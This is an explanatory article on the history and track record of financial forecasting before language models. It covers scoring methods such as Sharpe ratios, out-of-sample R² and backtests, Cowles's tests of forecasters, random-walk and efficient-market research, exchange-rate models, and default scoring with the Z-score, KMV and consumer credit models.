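# Machine-learning forecasting in finance before large language models: history and track record

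## How a market forecast is made and scored

Financial forecasting uses past data to estimate what prices, risks or borrowers will do next. Banks, funds and academics have done it with statistical models for decades. Since the late 1980s they have also used machine learning, a family of methods that fit flexible models, often with many inputs, and choose among them by how well they predict. Economists have checked market forecasts against later prices since 1933, so they already had a ninety-year record of which kinds of forecast had proved accurate when people began asking language models (the programs behind chatbots) to pick stocks in 2023.

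### What there is to forecast

Most of that record concerns three targets. The first is the direction of a price, meaning whether a share, a currency or a whole market will rise or fall. The second is *volatility*, the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, which measures how much a price swings in either direction. The third is an event, usually a default, when a borrower fails to repay. For a single company, the three forecasts might be that its shares will gain 1% next month, that their daily returns will have a standard deviation of 2%, and that the company has a 3% chance of missing a bond payment within the year.

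Direction is much the hardest. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, put the expected return on a typical stock at about 5% a year above cash and its volatility at nearly 40%, so the noise is eight times the size of the thing to be found. (All three worked at AQR, a firm that sells quantitative investment strategies, and had no commercial reason to talk the problem up.)

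The signal is weak because traders compete for it. Suppose a trader has reliable information that a share now priced at $100 will be worth $103 next month. She buys today, which pushes the price up, and keeps buying while it is still profitable, until the price is close to $103 and next month's rise has already happened. After that, only unexpected news moves the price. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, describe prices themselves as predictions, so anyone forecasting a return is betting against a forecast other investors have already made. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that stable patterns "self-destruct" once enough investors find them, so a model that correctly describes the past can be useless afterwards.

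Some predictability survives because exploiting it may be risky, cost too much in trading, or break the law on inside information. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn abnormal returns. A related idea is the *random walk*, a series whose past changes don't help predict the next one, like the running total of heads minus tails in a string of coin tosses.

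Acting on a forecast of volatility or default does not erase the pattern, as it can with returns. A trader who foresees a turbulent week can buy options, which pushes up their price, but the week will still be turbulent. A bank that foresees a default can refuse the loan, but the applicant's finances are as weak as before. Israel and colleagues cite research going back to Robert Engle in 1982 showing that market risk is highly predictable even where returns are not.

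### Measuring a return

An asset's return is hard to judge without knowing what a riskless asset earned over the same period. The *excess return* is the asset's return minus the riskless return. If a share returned 7% in a year when government bills paid 4%, its excess return was 3%.

The *Sharpe ratio* is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, usually stated per year. A fund that averages 6% a year above cash with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If returns are independent of each other, multiplying the ratio for one period by the square root of the number of periods in a year gives the yearly ratio (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*). The average return grows in proportion to the number of periods, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, because independent ups and downs partly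 cancel. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) reports a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 for US stocks since 1871, or 0.374 a year.

*Alpha* is the part of a portfolio's return that a stated model of risk does not explain. If a portfolio tends to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market earns 5% above cash in a year, the model predicts that the portfolio will earn 6% above cash. If the portfolio earns 8% above cash, its alpha is 2%. Alpha depends on the model, so the 2% may disappear if the model includes a second source of risk, such as a tilt towards small companies. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) gives examples of predictive models with statistically significant returns but no alpha, because the returns came from risks that investors were already known to be paid for taking.

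### What a 51% forecaster earns

If a model is right 51% of the time and each bet wins or loses 1% of the stake, the mean gain per bet is 0.51 × 1% − 0.49 × 1% = 0.02%. The standard deviation is almost exactly 1%, so the Sharpe ratio of a single bet is 0.02. The yearly ratio is about 0.02 × √N, where N is the number of independent bets in a year.

| Independent bets a year | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Chance of a losing year | Sharpe ratio after a cost of 0.01% per bet |
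| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.2 | 42% | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2% | 1.0 |

With the same skill, making 100 bets a year is worse than holding the stock market, while making 10,000 is an excellent business. But a trading cost of 0.02% per bet, or $2 on a $10,000 trade, removes the profit in every row. At 0.03%, the trader making 10,000 bets does worst, with a Sharpe ratio of −1.

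The number of bets also determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. For a strategy with no skill, the estimated yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about one divided by the square root of the number of years, according to Bailey and colleagues. A trader making 100 of these bets a year would need a century of results for the estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero, while a trader making 10,000 would need a year.

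The formula counts only independent bets, and most bets in finance are not independent. Israel and colleagues looked at 100 widely studied portfolios of US stocks, sorted by company size and by how cheap the shares were, and found an average correlation of 71% between pairs. A hundred equal bets with that correlation would spread risk about as well as 1.4 independent ones. A model that covers 3,000 stocks every month therefore makes far fewer than 36,000 independent bets a year.

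### What a small R² is worth

A count of right calls ignores how big the moves were. Researchers therefore often score return forecasts by *out-of-sample R²*, the share by which a model's squared errors fall below those of a simple benchmark. In the version Campbell and Thompson use, the benchmark is the historical average return, and both forecasts for a month draw only on data from before it:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the historical average's squared errors)

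If the average's squared errors sum to 1,000 and the model's sum to 995, the R² is 0.5%. If the model's sum to 1,010, the R² is −1%, and the investor would have done better to ignore the model. A worthless predictor should score slightly below zero because fitting it to noisy data adds error. Campbell and Thompson therefore note that a score of exactly zero is weak evidence of some predictability.

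The scores look tiny to anyone used to other fields. The 51% forecaster above has an R² of 0.04%. To find out what such numbers are worth, Campbell and Thompson considered an investor who splits money between stocks and a riskless asset, and who values expected return minus γ/2 times the variance, where γ measures dislike of risk. Write S for the Sharpe ratio of stocks over one period. Without a forecast the investor holds a constant share in stocks and earns an average excess return of S²/γ. With one, the investor holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and earns (S² + R²) ÷ (γ(1 − R²)). The difference is

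gain = (1/γ) × R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)

Dividing this by the S²/γ that the investor would earn without the forecast gives roughly R²/S² when R² and S² are both small. An R² should therefore be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, which is also small over a month (0.108² is about 1.2%). One of their predictors, the ratio of ten-year average company earnings to share prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a 36% increase in the investor's average excess return. For an investor with γ = 3, that adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to an average excess return of a little under 5%.

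The 1.7-point gain somewhat overstates the forecast's value, because part of it comes from taking more risk and the formula lets the investor borrow without limit. When Campbell and Thompson barred short sales (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaper), capped stocks at 150% of the portfolio and adjusted for the added risk, they commonly found modest but worthwhile gains, worth about 0.5% a year before trading costs.

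The formula also helps identify implausibly good results. A monthly R² of 10% would raise the same investor's average excess return more than tenfold, and Campbell and Thompson advise suspecting that regressions this good are spurious. Higher scores are believable over longer horizons, but fewer observations are available. Using a similar earnings ratio, Israel and colleagues fitted US stock returns from 1926 to 2018 and got an R² of 0.5% at one month, from 1,115 observations, and 29.6% at five years, from 19. Both figures are optimistic because they were measured on the data used to fit the model. Researchers can't run an experiment to produce more five-year periods, so they have to wait for them.

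### Tests on past data

A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past data. For example, it could calculate what $1,000 would have become if an investor had bought the previous year's ten best-performing stocks every January since 1980. Nearly every claim in this field begins with a backtest because backtests are easy to run, but they go wrong in two main ways.

*Overfitting* means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data that do not recur. Bailey and colleagues use the example of a popular trading rule, which is to own a stock whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, with m shorter than n. If m and n can each be up to 200 days, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and a computer will quickly find the most profitable one. That pair's profit may be due only to the stock's luck in those years. *Data snooping* means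 trying many models on the same data and reporting the best without correcting for the search.

The standard defence is an *out-of-sample test*, which scores the model on data that played no part in fitting or choosing it. A researcher might fit a model on 1970 to 1999 and score it on 2000 to 2009. In many fields, setting aside a random portion of the data is enough, as Liang (2025) describes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. With market data, a random split can train the model on data from after the day it forecasts, such as using Tuesday and Thursday to forecast Wednesday. Careful studies instead use a walk-forward test, which fits the model on everything up to a date, forecasts the next period, then moves the date forward and repeats.

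*Look-ahead error* is letting a model use information that was not available on the date of the forecast, and splitting the data does not prevent it. Company accounts are the clearest example. A database dates the figures for a year ending on December 31 to that day, but no outsider has seen them in early January. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on automated stock trading, deals with this by treating all accounts as unknown until 60 days after the period ends. The 60-day delay is still approximate, since the smallest US companies have 90 days to file an annual report.

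Nikolopoulos describes subtler versions as common. A researcher might rescale each input using its average over the whole sample, including future data, or test a strategy only on companies that still exist today, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, cite a 2025 correction by Zhang and colleagues in which a machine-learning strategy's reported advantage disappeared once each input was dated to when investors could first have had it.

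Even a test that handles dates carefully can also be weakened by what the researcher already knows. A researcher who in 2015 holds back the years 2005 to 2014 has lived through them and knows that banks did badly in 2008. A *prospective test* avoids this problem because forecasters record their forecasts before the outcomes exist. Few researchers have followed the example of Leinweber and Sisk, whom Bailey and colleagues single out for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the following six months of data.

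### From forecast to profit

Even a forecast that passes such a test still has to be turned into profit. Zhu and Cai describe this process as a series of steps, each of which can fail. A simplified version has five steps.

| Step | What happens | One way to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The forecaster assembles the facts available on the date | Accounts enter the data before publication |
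| Signal | A model turns the facts into a forecast | The pattern was an accident of the sample |
| Positions | A rule turns forecasts into holdings | The plan requires shorting shares that nobody will lend |
| Orders | A trader or program buys and sells | The price moves before the orders go through |
| Costs | Fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, the orders' own effect on the price, and borrowing charges come off the return | The charges exceed the edge |

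A high R² is evidence about the second step only if the first was sound. A backtest covers more rows of the table, but usually relies on assumptions for the last two. Zhu and Cai point out that returns reported as "net of costs" are net only of the costs the study modeled.

Israel and colleagues warn that more sophisticated models are more likely to find their extra predictability in the assets that are most expensive to trade, where high trading costs have kept investors from exploiting it. A better forecast can therefore produce a lower return after costs.

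Larger orders also cost more per dollar traded. Suppose the 51% forecaster's own buying moves the price against each bet by 0.005% on a $1 million order, and this impact grows with the square root of the order's size. At $16 million the impact reaches 0.02%, which cancels the profit. The most profitable order is about $7 million, and investing more than that reduces the total profit. *Capacity* is the amount of money a strategy can manage before its own trades remove its profit. Limited capacity is why firms that trade within milliseconds cannot take in a large pension fund's savings, even though they have the abundant data and thousands of bets that, by the arithmetic above, help a forecaster.

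Investors can also lose money on a correct forecast because of *crowding*. This happens when many investors hold similar positions, so that one investor's selling causes losses for the rest. If ten funds own the same fifty stocks because of the same signal and one has to sell quickly to raise cash, the other nine lose money that week.

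## 1933 to 1983: the first tests of forecasters and the random walk

### Cowles tests the forecasters

In 1927 the American economist Alfred Cowles began collecting stock-market advice sold by financial publishers and records of the stocks large institutions bought. He published the results in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933). According to a passage quoted by The Irrelevant Investor, he had hoped to find people who could forecast, because their success might reveal which economic theories were sound.

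Cowles examined 45 agencies. Twenty fire insurance companies and 16 financial services picked individual stocks, and 25 publications forecast the market as a whole (some agencies belonged to two groups). The agencies made their picks and forecasts before prices moved, so the test was prospective, unlike most later studies. The table gives his main results, which Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reprints.

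| Group | Task | Period | Average result per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 financial services | Pick stocks (about 7,500 recommendations) | January 1928 to July 1932 | 1.43% worse than the average stock |
| 20 fire insurers | Pick stocks | 1928 to 1931 | 1.20% worse than the average stock |
| 24 publications | Forecast the market | January 1928 to June 1932 | 4% worse than the average random forecast |

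Some agencies did well, so Cowles had to work out how well they could have done by luck. He used playing cards to simulate random portfolios, more than a decade before physicists at Los Alamos made such simulations famous, as Edwards notes in *Eighty-one years later*. For the market forecasts, he generated 24 imaginary records using random choices. The best real forecaster did no better than the best of these, and the worst real forecasters did worse than the worst of them.

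The forecasters' bad records were probably due more to optimism than to worse-than-chance judgment. In 1931, when the market fell 54%, the publications made sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones. A random forecaster is in stocks about half the time, so a forecaster who was usually bullish would do worse than a random one in a crash.

Four and a half years dominated by one crash is a short test. In a follow-up, *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944), Cowles extended 11 of the records, seven of them to 1943. He also explained how he turned vague prose into numbers. Two readers graded each forecast for bullishness, and their average grade set the fraction q of an imaginary investor's money that went into stocks, from 0 (fully bearish) to 1 (fully bullish). If the market's return in a week is r, the investor's money grows by a factor of 1 + qr. The benchmark always keeps half its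 money in stocks. Multiplying the weekly factors together gives

index of performance = (product of all 1 + qr) ÷ (product of all 1 + r/2) − 1

Suppose a forecaster is fully invested while the market rises 20%, out while it rises 25%, and fully invested again while it falls 20%. The forecaster ends with 0.96 times the original money and the benchmark with 1.11 times, so the index is about −14%.

Over the longer period, the 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by 6.02% a year and the worst trailed it by 5.62%, about the spread that luck might produce. Cowles warned readers to discount the top record because it was the best of 11. Even the 0.2% may overstate forecasters' skill, since more than half of the original 24 publications had closed by then. Forecasters also remained optimistic. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish,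 although the market was falling for more than half of the period. Cowles suspected that readers prefer good news and that a gloomy forecaster could not stay in business for long.

Cowles did find one record that he could not attribute to chance. The agency with the best results from 1928 on, which he never named, had published forecasts since 1903. Following them for 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year after brokerage charges, against 10.9% from holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial average. Cowles had chosen the agency for its results after 1927, so the earlier years are almost an out-of-sample test, except that he could not have chosen an agency that had gone out of business before 1928.

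The agency's three successive forecasters believed that price movements tend to continue, so they waited for the market to turn and then followed it. Cowles thought the statistics he had compiled with Herbert Jones supported them. In 1,200 months of stock prices from 1836 to 1935, the two had counted 748 cases in which prices moved in the same direction as the month before and 450 in which they reversed. That is a 62.5% chance of continuation, more than eight standard deviations from what coin tosses would give.

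Part of that pattern came from averaging the data. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010) reports that Cowles and the economist Holbrook Working both showed this in 1960. If prices jump in the last week of March, the March average rises a little and the April average rises a lot, so a single jump looks like two rises in a row. When monthly figures average daily prices that follow a pure random walk, this effect alone produces continuations about 58% of the time. The agency's 40-year record does not depend on the averaging, but the pattern that remains without it is a much weaker explanation of why the method worked. Nobody could test the method directly, because the forecasters never reduced it to rules that someone else could apply.

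### The dispute over Hamilton

Cowles also evaluated the forecasts of William Peter Hamilton, the editor of *The Wall Street Journal* and the best-known practitioner of the Dow Theory, a set of rules for recognizing long market trends from the movements of stock averages. Hamilton announced 90 changes in the market's direction from 1904 to 1929, and Cowles judged 45 right and 45 wrong. An investor who followed Hamilton over that period would have earned 12% a year, while the stocks in the Dow Jones average earned 15.5%.

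Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reexamined Hamilton's editorials and reached the opposite conclusion from Cowles. They found that Hamilton's advice produced high Sharpe ratios and positive alphas. In 1933 Robert Rhea, another Dow theorist, had already raised the objection behind their paper, that Cowles compared returns without adjusting for risk.

Both readings can be true because an investor who followed Hamilton did not own stocks all the time. If riskless bills paid 5% a year, Hamilton's follower earned 7% above cash and the market earned 10.5% above cash. If the follower's portfolio moved, on average, half as much as the market, its expected return under a simple risk model was 5.25% above cash, which leaves an alpha of 1.75%. The follower's Sharpe ratio would also beat the market's if the portfolio had less than two-thirds of the market's volatility. The follower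 ended up poorer than someone who held stocks throughout, but Hamilton's calls may still have contained information. A count of 45 right calls and 45 wrong ones can't show whether they did, because it gives a call that avoided a crash the same weight as one that missed a small rise.

Brown and colleagues have the stronger argument about method, and Hamilton's record may be good once it is adjusted for risk. But he is only one forecaster, whom they describe as Wall Street's most famous chartist, and famous forecasters are likely to have better records than most. *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (1994) adjusted for risk in a similar way across a whole industry. It compared the advice of 237 newsletters from 1980 to 1992 with buy-and-hold portfolios of the same variance, and only a small number of the newsletters appeared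 to earn more.

### Prices as a random walk

Forecasters may fail because they are poor at their job, or because there is very little to forecast. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had proposed the second explanation in 1900. He argued that speculation should be a fair game, in which a speculator's expected profit is zero, and he gave the first statement and test of the random walk. Economists ignored his work for about sixty years, according to *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), the review that brought this research together.

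The statistician Maurice Kendall reached the same idea from data in 1953. He studied weekly changes in 19 indices of British industrial shares and in the prices of New York cotton and Chicago wheat, looking for *serial correlation*, a relationship between one change and the next. He found so little that the series looked "almost as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price. Kendall expected most economists to reject the idea.

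Later tests on individual stocks supported his conclusion, with a small qualification. Fama calculated the correlation between one day's price change and the next for each of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones average from about 1957 to 1962. The correlations averaged 0.026, and eleven were statistically significant. But with more than a thousand days of data, even a correlation of 0.06 is significant, and it explains only 0.36% of the variation in the next day's change.

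Fama thought a daily R² of 0.36% was probably too small to matter. Whether it was depends on trading costs. By Campbell and Thompson's arithmetic, an R² that high would be extremely valuable if trading were free. But if a stock with daily volatility of 1.5% rises by 1.5%, a correlation of 0.06 predicts a further rise of only 0.09%. Even a floor trader, who owned a seat on the New York exchange and paid no commission, spent about 0.1% to buy and then sell.

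Tests of trading rules gave similar results. Sidney Alexander studied *filters*. A 5% filter buys when the price has risen 5% from a low, then sells and goes short when it has fallen 5% from a high. Alexander tried filters of 1% to 50% on daily prices from 1897 to 1959 and eventually advised readers who paid commissions to look elsewhere for a way to beat buy-and-hold. Fama and Marshall Blume found that short-run prices were slightly predictable, enough for filters of 0.5% to 1.5% to beat buy-and-hold before costs. But these filters traded so often that even a floor trader's costs of 0.1% removed the advantage.

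### From random walk to market efficiency

By the early 1960s economists had plenty of evidence for the random walk but no rigorous theory of why prices should behave that way. Paul Samuelson supplied one in 1965, using futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. Suppose the price of a wheat future, F, always equals traders' best estimate of what wheat will cost on the delivery date. Then

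expected value of tomorrow's F, given what traders know today = today's F

The reason is that nobody can expect to revise a best estimate in a particular direction. Suppose traders will learn tomorrow whether frost has damaged the wheat crop. They will expect wheat to cost $5.40 at delivery if it has and $4.60 if it hasn't. If the two are equally likely, the futures contract trades at $5.00 today and will move 40 cents up or down tomorrow. The price of wheat itself can still follow a predictable seasonal pattern, because the futures price already allows for it.

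Samuelson's result is weaker than a random walk. It implies only that the average price change is unpredictable, whereas a strict random walk also requires the distribution of price changes to stay the same from day to day. Fama noted that large daily changes tend to be followed by large changes in either direction, which violates the strict random walk but doesn't help anyone predict whether prices will rise or fall.

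Fama extended the argument from futures to markets in general. He called a market *efficient* if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted the tests into three forms by the information they covered.

| Form | Information that prices should reflect | Typical test | Fama's verdict in 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Past prices | Serial correlations, filters | No important evidence against it |
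| Semi-strong | All public information | How fast prices adjust to earnings reports or stock splits | No important evidence against it |
| Strong | All information, including private | Whether insiders or fund managers have profitable private knowledge | Limited evidence against it |

The publications Cowles tested drew mostly on public information, so their failure fits the semi-strong form of market efficiency. Fama called efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that he did not expect to be literally true. Later evidence has supported his view, most strikingly the decades of profits at Medallion, a fund run by the trading firm Renaissance Technologies.

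Every such test depends on a model of risk, because an efficient market can still pay investors for bearing risk. A strategy beats the market only if it earns alpha, and its alpha depends on the model chosen. Suppose shares in small companies earn 3% a year more than other shares for several decades. Investors may have overlooked small companies, which would make the market inefficient. Or small companies may be riskier in a way that the model leaves out, and the 3% compensates investors for that risk. Returns alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a test that rejects efficiency may have rejected only the model of risk. Economists call this the *joint hypothesis problem*. It is why Brown and colleagues could reverse Cowles's verdict on Hamilton by changing how they adjusted for risk.

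How hard this makes the hypothesis to refute depends on the horizon. Over a day, the expected return on a stock is a few hundredths of a percent under any sensible model, so a strategy that earned 1% a day after costs would be hard to explain as a reward for risk. Over years, the choice of model matters far more, and the later disputes about published stock-market predictors mostly concern horizons of a month or longer.

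### The first computer models

For his own study, Cowles had acquired a Hollerith punched-card machine to work on a correlation problem with 24 variables, but he found it ill-suited to the job, according to Daily Speculations' *Alfred Cowles* (2024). By the early 1960s computers could do more, and researchers began to use them in two different ways.

Geoffrey Clarkson, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied how a bank's investment officer chose stocks for trust accounts, partly by having the officer think aloud, and wrote the steps into a program. The program worked out whether a client needed growth or income, checked each stock on an approved list against a series of conditions, and spread the money across industries. Given real accounts, it picked most of the same stocks as the officer. The imitation was impressive, but it was no evidence of forecasting skill, because a faithful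 copy of the officer would beat the market only if the officer did.

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins took the other route, which was to let the data choose the model. Their 1970 book, *Time Series Analysis*, set out a procedure that forecasters still use. The forecaster first converts a drifting series into a stable one, usually by taking the change from one period to the next. The correlations between changes at different lags then suggest which past values to include. After estimating the equation, the forecaster checks whether its errors still contain a pattern, and if they do, starts again. One of the simplest models is

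y(t) = c + φ × y(t − 1) + error

where y(t) is this month's change and y(t − 1) last month's. If c is 0.1%, φ is 0.3 and last month's change was 2%, the forecast for this month is 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.7%. More elaborate versions add further lags and past forecast errors.

The random walk is the special case in which c and φ are both zero, so the best forecast of the next price is the current one. An estimated φ of 0.03 for a stock or a currency more or less matches Kendall's result. The random walk is much harder to beat than it looks because it has no coefficients to estimate, and therefore no estimation error.

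### Exchange rates and the random walk

Exchange rates seemed a better prospect than stocks, because economists had theories about what moved them. After the major currencies began to float in 1973, several teams built equations that explained past rates well. Most were versions of

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(i − i\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅(TB − TB\*) + error

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of money supply and output, i is the short-term interest rate, π is expected inflation and TB is the trade balance. Asterisks indicate the foreign country's values. If a₁ is 1 and the US money supply grows 5% more than Germany's, the mark should cost about 5% more dollars, other things being equal.

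Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested three models of this family in two 1983 papers. The models included different terms, and a₃ had opposite signs in two of them. A higher US interest rate weakens the dollar in one model by reducing demand for it, but strengthens the dollar in the other, where prices adjust slowly.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from the 1970s on the dollar against the mark, the pound, the yen and a weighted basket of currencies, and ran a walk-forward test with forecasts up to twelve months ahead. They gave the models a large advantage over the random walk. To forecast December's exchange rate in January, for example, the models used the actual money supply and interest rates for December, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. The random walk used only January's exchange rate.

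The exchange-rate models still failed to beat the random walk. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, recalled that the random walk's typical error was almost never larger than a model's, in either squared or absolute terms. Standard time-series models did no better. Rogoff claimed only that the random walk was no worse than the models, not that it was the best possible forecaster.

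Since the models had the true inputs, surprises in the economy could not explain their poor forecasts. The estimated coefficients could still have been off by chance, because the researchers had less than ten years of data. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, tested this possibility by replacing the estimates with a wide range of values from economic theory and earlier research. At horizons of up to a year, the models did poorly across the whole range.

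The remaining possibility was a fault in the equations themselves. The relationships may have shifted over time, so that coefficients from 1975 no longer held in 1979, or the equations may have omitted something important, such as changes in the extra return investors demanded for holding a risky currency. Meese and Rogoff examined the models' components and could not find a single main cause. Either fault can stay hidden when a researcher fits an equation to past data, because the coefficients adjust to fit those years.

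Charles Engel and Kenneth West later partly defended the models. An exchange rate depends on what traders expect far into the future, so it can behave almost like a random walk even when money supplies and output are predictable. Rogoff accepted that this might explain why exchange rates are hard to forecast, but pointed out that it does not explain why the models did so badly even when they were given the true inputs.

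The models did better at horizons beyond two years. This is plausible, because exchange rates drift slowly back towards levels that equalize prices between countries, but a sample of about eight years contains only four separate two-year periods. The currencies of commodity exporters, such as Australia and Canada, were another exception, because they move with the world prices of those countries' exports.

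Meese and Rogoff's sample was small and came from an unsettled decade, so many economists expected the models to improve as data accumulated. In a later paper, *Was it Real?*, they found that the models performed "somewhat less badly" in the early 1980s. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, tested newer models and found that none consistently beat the random walk on squared error. Some predicted the direction of change better than chance, but a model that worked for one currency in one period would not necessarily work in the next.

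## Since 1968: forecasts of loan default and volatility

Forecasters had far more success with defaults and volatility than with exchange rates. By 1968, a formula with five inputs could identify most manufacturers that were about to go bankrupt.

### The Z-score

Bank analysts had long judged companies by ratios from their accounts, usually one at a time. But ratios can conflict, as when a company is losing money but has plenty of cash. Edward Altman, a finance professor, combined them into a single score in *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy* (1968). He took 33 American manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and matched them with 33 survivors of similar size from the same industries. He began with 22 ratios and tried many combinations on a computer before settling on five, according to his later paper *Predicting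 Financial Distress of Companies* (2000).

His method, discriminant analysis, finds the weights that push the average scores of the two groups as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each group. The formula, in its usual rounded form, is

Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

| Ratio | Average for bankrupt companies | Average for survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁: working capital (short-term assets minus short-term liabilities) ÷ total assets | −6.1% | 41.4% |
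| X₂: retained earnings (profits kept since the company began, minus losses) ÷ total assets | −62.6% | 35.5% |
| X₃: earnings before interest and tax ÷ total assets | −31.8% | 15.4% |
| X₄: market value of shares ÷ total liabilities | 40.1% | 247.7% |
| X₅: sales ÷ total assets | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

In Altman's sample, every company that scored below 1.81 went bankrupt and every company that scored above 2.99 survived. A single cutoff of about 2.67 misclassified the fewest companies. Here is an imaginary manufacturer with $100 million of assets, before and after a bad year.

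| | Good year | Bad year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working capital | $20 million | $5 million |
| Retained earnings | $25 million | $15 million |
| Earnings before interest and tax | $10 million | −$8 million |
| Market value of shares | $60 million | $18 million |
| Total liabilities | $50 million | $60 million |
| Sales | $150 million | $130 million |
| Z-score | 3.14 | 1.49 |

The first score is 1.2 × 0.20 + 1.4 × 0.25 + 3.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1.20 + 1.0 × 1.50 = 3.14. A year later the company has fallen from the safe zone to the distressed one. More than two-thirds of the drop comes from X₃ and X₄, the ratios that contain the company's earnings and share price.

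Altman then checked how early the score would have identified the bankrupt companies in his sample.

| Years before bankruptcy | Share of bankrupt companies identified |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 36% |

(The rise in the fifth year is probably noise, since it amounts to two or three companies.)

The 94% mostly held up on new data, although it was an in-sample result from a search through 22 ratios and so should have shrunk. The formula identified 24 of 25 bankrupt companies in a second sample, and between 82% and 94% in three later samples of companies that failed between 1969 and 1999. Few models in finance have lasted as long, and Altman still described it in *A fifty-year retrospective on credit risk models* as the standard against which most other default models are measured.

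However, the task was easier than it sounds. The last accounts before bankruptcy were on average only seven and a half months old when the company filed. By then the average failing company had lost almost a third of the value of its assets in a year, before paying any interest.

False alarms were a bigger problem than the original test suggested, because half of the companies in that test went bankrupt. Altman (2002), in *Revisiting Credit Scoring Models in a Basel 2 Environment*, put the real proportion at perhaps 2% to 6% a year and reported that over 20% of US industrial companies scored below 1.81 in 1999. At that cutoff, the formula identified 84% of failures in the late 1990s. If 30 companies in 1,000 were going to fail, it would therefore flag about 25 of them, along with some 175 companies that would survive. A flagged company would have a one-in-eight chance of failing, which is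 four times the average and useful for a bank to know when setting an interest rate.

A later rival, sold by the firm KMV, relied more heavily on share prices. It built on a 1974 insight of the economist Robert Merton, that shareholders own something like an option. If a company's assets are worth more than its debts, they keep the difference, and if not, they can walk away. KMV worked backwards from the share price to the value and volatility of the company's assets, and then calculated

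distance to default = (value of assets − debt level that triggers default) ÷ (value of assets × volatility)

A company with assets worth $100 million, a default trigger of $70 million and asset volatility of 15% a year is two standard deviations from default. KMV then looked up how often companies at that distance had defaulted in the past.

Both approaches depend on honest accounts. The energy company Enron had kept about half of its liabilities off its balance sheet, and neither the Z-score nor KMV's model predicted its bankruptcy. In June 2001, six months before Enron filed, a version of the Z-score did give it the equivalent of a B bond rating, well below the BBB that the rating agencies still assigned.

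### Scoring consumers

A bank with millions of card customers can't have an analyst study each one. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, trace research on consumer scoring back to the 1940s and report that over 90% of top US lenders use the FICO score, created by the Fair Isaac Corporation. A traditional scorecard estimates an equation of the form

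log(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are facts such as missed payments or the share of a credit limit already in use. The lender then rescales the result into points. If every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and a score of 660 means odds of 30 to 1, then 700 means odds of 120 to 1, and the chance of default falls from 3.2% to 0.8%.

Scores like these rank borrowers well, but the default rate at a given score can change. Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010), in *Consumer Credit Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*, found this in the records of a large US bank. In 2007 and 2008, customers with lower scores still defaulted more often, but the default rate at any given score rose as the economy weakened.

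The three tried to build a forecast that would react faster. Their data covered January 2005 to April 2009 and included customers' credit files, account balances, and individual transactions, which the bank had sorted into 138 categories. Transactions can show signs of trouble before a customer misses a payment. Over any six months, 5.3% of customers fell at least 90 days behind, but the rate was 10.8% among those whose pay deposits had recently dropped sharply.

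Khandani and colleagues used a decision tree, which sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether a customer's card debt exceeds ten months' income and, if it does, the next might be whether their pay has fallen. The computer picks the questions that best separate defaulters from the rest, and prunes branches that add too little. Since only about 2% of accounts defaulted, they also used *boosting*, which trains one tree after another and gives extra weight to the customers the previous tree misclassified. If a tree's weighted error rate is e, each misclassified customer's weight is multiplied by (1 − e)/e, so an error rate of 20% quadruples it.

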